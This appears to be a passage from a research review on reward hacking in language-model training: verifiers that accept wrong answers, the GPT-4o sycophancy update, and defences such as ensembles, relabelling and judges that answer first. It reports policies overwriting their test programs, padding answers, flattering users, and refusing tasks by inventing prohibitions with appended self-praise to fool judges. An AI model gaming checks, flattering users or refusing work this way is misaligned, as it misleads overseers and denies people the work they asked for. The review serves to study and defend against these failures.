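Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a process reward model that had resisted gradient-based attacks. When they rephrased the policy's solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain came from how the solutions were worded.

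Even a verifier that makes no random errors can accept wrong answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and must state a logical rule that explains them. Suppose the examples are trains, some of which go east. A model could give a real rule, such as that trains with a red carriage go east, or it could just list the eastbound trains by name. The verifier accepts both answers because it tests only whether the stated rule gives the right labels.

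In a training run that used this checker as the reward, the checker's score began to diverge from the true score at about step 250. Gupta and Joshi put the gap at 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. True quality stalled but did not collapse. A developer who had stopped the run at step 200 would have had little reason to distrust the checker. The shortcut did not appear when Helff and colleagues trained with a stricter checker, which also tests the answer on a logically equivalent version of the task.

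### A task with an exact true reward

In most of these experiments, the gold label could itself be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly.

The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to find every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the features that matter and no others.

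The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against verifiers with different flaws and scored the results with the exact program. The policy's true score before training was 0.73. Where the table gives two figures, each is from a separate run.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.84, 0.91 |
| AI judge identifies the cited features | 0.87 |
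| Access rules with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| 5% random errors per feature | 0.82 |
| 15% random errors per feature | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.71 |
| Checks that relevant features are cited | 0.69 |
| Checks that cited features are sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |

The policy trained with the AI judge did as well as the policies trained on the exact reward, which averaged 0.87. This is encouraging but limited evidence for AI judges, because it comes from one run and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, not whether they were the right ones.

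The last two verifiers in the table did not penalize irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three and five others. The sufficiency check gives it full marks, but the explanation's precision is only 3/8, and the exact reward, an F1 score combining precision and recall, is about 0.55. In the first run with this check, the verifier's score on new requests reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

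The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group got the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss in true score, measured against training on the exact reward:

loss ≈ b · s · u

Here s is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps in which rewards differed within a group. The constant b was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted loss is 0.22 for verifiers that overrate and 0.09 for those that underrate.

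This supports the idea that damage grows in proportion to a verifier's errors, but the formula did not replicate well. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and hardware, b fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Overrating was still worse than underrating, but the size of the damage changed. The loss from the sufficiency check was 0.22 in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and more training, and none accounted for the difference.

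The training method can also turn a mild decline into a collapse. With 15% random errors, the true score ended at 0.68 in one run that used gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, and at 0.08 in an earlier version of the experiment without it. So a collapse does not prove that the policy found a particularly bad error in the verifier.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers can also miss a decline that is well under way. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. When one user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", it called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update on April 28.

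OpenAI explained what had happened in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to Lambert's summary, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and this reward outweighed the main ones during reinforcement learning. Lambert suspects that training favours whichever reward is easiest to raise.

The update looked good on offline benchmarks, and users in a live comparison preferred it. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI's deployment checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The live comparison probably could not have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up ratings, namely what users liked at the time.

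This case doesn't show how quickly quality fell during training, because OpenAI wasn't tracking the aspect of quality that declined. It does weaken the claim that harm from an imperfect verifier is visible, since a slow decline is useful as a warning only if the developer measures what is declining.

A list of grading criteria, called a rubric, can have the same problem. In the study of medical answers described earlier, by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge's errors did not trend upward. But according to Gupta and Joshi, other judges not given the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric left out things that made answers good, which a more accurate judge can't correct. The size of the decline also depends on how bad the rubric is. In a separate study, reversing a rubric's criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria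 out lowered it only moderately.

### What separates mild decline from collapse

These experiments differ in too many ways for any comparison between them to isolate a single cause. But several differences between the mild and abrupt cases could plausibly explain the outcomes.

A policy can exploit a verifier's error only if it can produce outputs that trigger it. Khalifa and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, gave policies a test program that they could overwrite. Two of eight policies learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance levelled off. In another experiment, the policies first imitated a set of solutions, 1.2% of which cheated in this way. Two of six policies then began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The few examples of cheating had apparently made the error easier to produce.

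More capable policies may find more of the verifier's errors. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat experiments, the sufficiency check did almost no measurable harm to a weak policy (a loss of 0.02). When they gave the same model better initial training, the loss rose to 0.09. This is a reason for caution about the mild result with small programming models.

Whether quality collapses also depends on whether one trick works on many tasks. A model can give an empty answer to any question and use flattery in almost any conversation. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task usually fails the tests for the next. Zhang's check before training found leaks in only 77 of 250 tasks, and exploiting them would have required different wrong programs. Training can reinforce each of these mistakes without teaching the model a habit that raises the reward on every task.

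The policy's room for error also matters, since high accuracy limits the damage as long as training preserves it.

Finally, correct answers compete with false positives for the same reward. A simple case shows how. Suppose a policy gives a certain correct answer with probability c and a certain wrong answer that the verifier accepts with probability h. The verifier rejects everything else. Both accepted answers score 1, and the average score is c + h. In the simple kind of policy described earlier, with one adjustable number per answer, a training step changes the ratio of the two answers as follows:

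change in ln(c/h) is proportional to (c − h) · (1 − c − h)

Whichever answer is already more likely, the correct one (c) or the accepted wrong one (h), becomes more likely relative to the other. With the same verifier and the same error, a policy that starts with c = 20% and h = 5% therefore moves towards the correct answer, while one that starts with c = 1% and h = 5% moves towards the wrong one. The ratio of c to h stops changing when the policy produces only accepted answers, because 1 − c − h is then zero.

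On hard tasks, a policy may sample no correct answers, so only false positives earn reward. Agrawal and colleagues found that their smaller policy sampled only wrong answers on 46% of the problems in the MATH collection and 83% of those in a harder one. Wu and Tang, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that policies were most likely to learn to overwrite their tests when legitimate rewards were scarce.

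However, a lack of competition from correct programs is not enough to cause a collapse. In Zhang's runs, every accepted program was a false positive in 12% to 14% of the groups that had any accepted programs. All the positive reinforcement in those groups went to programs that failed the extra tests, yet the share of such groups did not grow, probably because the errors were specific to their tasks.

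Longer training gives the policy more time to find an error and make it common, but no number of steps is safe for every verifier. The empty outputs took over within about 170 steps and the logic checker's score diverged after about 250, while the leaky tests caused no measured growth in false positives over 800. Exploitation can also recede before it becomes common. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the policies tried early on to overwrite the tests, failed, and stopped trying for a time. They later succeeded, and one policy ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the programming tasks.

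## What keeps a verifier accurate as outputs change

No number of training steps is safe for every verifier, so developers have tried other protections. They can limit optimization, combine several verifiers, retrain the verifier as the policy changes, train it on known attacks, or change how it reaches a verdict. There is little evidence for any of them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

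### Limits on optimization

Drawing fewer samples, stopping early and penalizing KL divergence all leave the verifier's errors in place and restrict how common those errors can become. For best-of-n the guarantee is strict, because no error can become more than n times as common. A limit on KL divergence guarantees much less. The smallest divergence that raises an error's share of the outputs from ε to q is

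KL = q · ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

The divergence needed to make a rare error common depends on ε only through its logarithm, so a modest divergence can be enough even for an extremely rare error. The table compares best-of-54, which has a divergence of at most 3 nats, with training whose divergence is limited to 3 nats.

| Error's share of ordinary outputs | Highest share, best-of-54 | Highest share, any policy within 3 nats |
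|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 53% |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 26% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000005% | 17% |

The last column is a worst case. A short run will probably never find the one-in-a-billion error because the search is difficult, but the KL limit does not prevent the run from finding it.

A KL penalty also discourages good changes. When Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained against a single reward model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling, and this penalty clearly lowered the final gold score. In the 2022 scaling experiment, a KL penalty gave no benefit beyond that of early stopping. Liu and colleagues report that adding a penalty did not stop their policies from exploiting the judges that gave only a rating.

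Early stopping avoids the decline in quality if the developer knows when to stop. The verifier's score can't identify that point, since it keeps rising after quality has peaked. A fixed KL limit isn't reliable either, because one of Wang's pairings moved roughly twice as far as another before the judge's false positive rate rose by the same proportion.

The remaining option is to use gold labels. If a developer labels 500 new outputs at each checkpoint and accuracy is near 50%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a fall of less than about 6 points could be chance. Using the same questions each time would reduce this error somewhat. The labels also have to be correct on optimized outputs. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's score kept rising while the policy refused to do its tasks, so a developer who relied on that judge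 would have had no reason to stop.

### Ensembles of reward models

Combining verifiers helps when their errors differ. If five verifiers each accept 20% of wrong answers and err independently, all five accept the same wrong answer only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵).

Coste and colleagues tested this in a version of the 2022 experiment with open models. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

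In best-of-n sampling, the gold score did not decline with the lowest-score or variance rule, even at 12,500 draws. With the mean, it declined when the labels were noisy, because one reward model's large overestimate can still raise the mean. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented the decline with no notable loss of quality.

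Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human-labelled data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretrained models disagreed about the best of 16 outputs more than half the time.

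This variety made the ensembles more useful. When a single reward model selected the best of n summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original policy's in 85.3% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model and 90% for an ensemble built from five pretrained models.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. If so, disagreement within an ensemble is a poor way to detect the extremal effect.

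Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose reward models share most of one network, and others whose weights are averaged into a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the efficient ensembles they knew of all started from one pretrained model, so they lack the variety that comes from separate pretraining, which is the more useful kind.

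### Why AI judges share false positives

Zhou argues that adding judges cannot solve the problem if they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it, which never falls as s rises. Even if the judges err independently at each level of plausibility, a panel of three that has to be unanimous has

FPR = average of q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s) ≥ FPR₁ · FPR₂ · FPR₃

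The earlier example, in which a judge accepts 5% of plain errors and 80% of convincing ones, shows why.

| Share of wrong answers that are convincing | FPR, one judge | FPR, three judges | Product of the three judges' FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.75% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 65% | 41% | 27% |

The panel is always better than a single judge, but its false positive rate rises 16-fold when the policy learns to make convincing errors. Zhou proves a similar result for majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. If the policy moves towards answers that each judge will almost certainly accept, the panel will almost certainly accept them too.

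In the self-play experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only when all three did still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers, barely fewer than the Llama judge alone. This was the lowest rate in three runs, which averaged 65%. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73% while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

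The theorem assumes that a single shared signal drives all the judges. That was only partly true here, since the correlations between their verdicts on wrong answers were 0.29 to 0.38. The theorem also does not apply to a verifier that uses different evidence, such as a test suite that runs the program. But AI judges built on larger models overlap too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. Methods that correct for such correlations have had mixed results on fixed test sets, and nobody had tried them in reinforcement learning.

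### New labels on the policy's current outputs

If a developer collects gold labels on the current policy's outputs, the measured FPR applies to the answers the verifier is now judging. Retraining the verifier on these labels also gives it examples of the kinds of outputs on which it had been extrapolating. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that a reward model trained only on the first policy's outputs has seen few that deserve a high score, so it can become miscalibrated on such outputs. Repeated labelling corrects this but takes time and money.

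According to Gupta and Joshi, a process reward model that stayed fixed lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. PRIME, a 2025 training method by Cui and colleagues, instead updates the process reward model during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME derives the scores for individual steps from labels on final answers alone, so nobody has to label the steps. This takes little effort for maths problems with known answers, but any errors in the final-answer check will affect the step scores.

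The 2022 paper only calculated what repeated rounds of labelling might achieve. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared answers that the latest policy had given to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

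In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at such divergences. It did so even when each reward model learned only from the newest labels, so a larger training set can't be the whole explanation. Combining the labels from all four rounds gave the best results. Averaging the scores or the weights of the small reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using only the latest one.

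Repeated labelling did not eliminate the problem. The gains shrank after the third round, and some decline in gold score remained after the fourth. In every round, the reward model's scores began to diverge from the gold scores again once the policy had moved beyond the newly labelled outputs.

Restarting each round from the original policy worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a new reward model. A developer who discovers a decline late should go back to an earlier checkpoint instead of trying to repair the policy by training it with a better verifier.

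Labels may also have to be very frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step, runs that had stalled progressed slowly instead. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger. Human labelers face the same difficulty as the verifier, since the evaluators described earlier also accepted more wrong answers after optimization.

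### Training on known attacks

Adversarial training targets specific errors by finding outputs that fool the judge, labeling them as wrong and training the judge on them. Li, Wu and Liu did this for the pass/fail judge that had caused five of ten runs to collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the mean number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets.

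But when Li and colleagues searched again, they found new strings that made the retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. The defended Go programs had the same weakness. The policy did not find the remaining errors during the runs, but a longer run or a more capable policy might. The evidence for the judge that Zhao and colleagues trained on truncated solutions is weaker, because they tested it only on fixed outputs.

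Written instructions are an even weaker defence. Liu and colleagues had seen attacks in preliminary runs, so they added rules against them to the gold judge's prompt before the main experiment. The policy still learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that prohibited it, mark the end of its response and then add a favourable assessment of the refusal. Adding rules against this specific trick did not help either.

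Repairs to ordinary software are more dependable, because a parser that requires a marked final answer applies that rule to every output. Ray's stricter verifiers accepted no wrong answers, but the tests covered only the kinds of wrong answer Ray had generated. Strict rules can also reject correct answers in unusual formats. When Ray compared two existing maths checkers, the stricter one accepted none of the 60 wrong answers, while the other accepted 10. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers, but the stricter one could parse only 76% of all answers, compared with 90% for the other.

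When the verifier is a test suite, the developer can repair the tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang could have removed about half of the false positives by repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks. The new tests need checking too, because in a separate study of software tasks, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### A judge that answers first

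Zhou's most effective defence was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and accept only if the two matched. The Qwen judge then accepted just 1.2% of the trained policy's wrong answers, even though it could see the candidate throughout. With its usual prompt, it had accepted about 90%. Telling it to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain reduced this only to 71.9%.

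The 1.2% comes from a subset with about 90 wrong answers, so it represents roughly one mistake. Zhou also used all 1,319 test questions to test a judge that never saw the candidate. It accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers produced before training, 1.0% of those produced after training, and 97% of the correct answers.

The low FPR has a simple explanation. Suppose the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate and the judge accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong candidate only if its own answer is wrong in the same way. Therefore

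FPR ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on the questions where the candidate is wrong)

The judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The rate of 71.9% was far above that, so the candidate had probably influenced the judge's solution despite the instruction to work independently.

A persuasive argument in the candidate can't raise this limit, because the judge doesn't use the argument. The limit can still rise if the policy's remaining errors fall on questions that the judge also gets wrong. Suppose the policy answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge gets 7% of questions wrong, all of them among the 10% that the policy gets wrong. The judge is then right on only 30% of the questions the policy gets wrong, so its FPR could reach 70%. Accepted wrong answers could still make up no more than 7% of all answers, because the judge can accept a wrong answer only on a question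 it gets wrong itself.

Zhou also based the training reward on the verdict of the judge that never saw the candidate. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so its FPR was below about 1% with 95% confidence. The ordinary judge's FPR had reached 89% on the same questions. These runs were short, with two rounds of training on 128 questions each, and the policy's accuracy barely changed.

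Such a judge in effect produces an answer key that contains its own mistakes. A policy gets the highest reward by always giving the judge's answer, so this reward does not favor a policy that is more accurate than the judge. A few mistakes in the key may not matter much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which replacing 10% of the reference answers with a model's own wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, averaged over five maths benchmarks.

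The judge must therefore be able to solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge choose among 16 programs. The test measured how far the judge's approval rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share of them that passed the real tests. Requiring an 8-billion-parameter judge to commit to its own solution first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points. The same requirement increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

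The remaining gap of 23 points also shows how much the method depends on exact matching. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge has to decide whether they are equivalent, and the bound no longer applies. Essays and advice have the same problem. When a task's solutions are much easier to check than to find, requiring the judge to solve the task first gives up that advantage.
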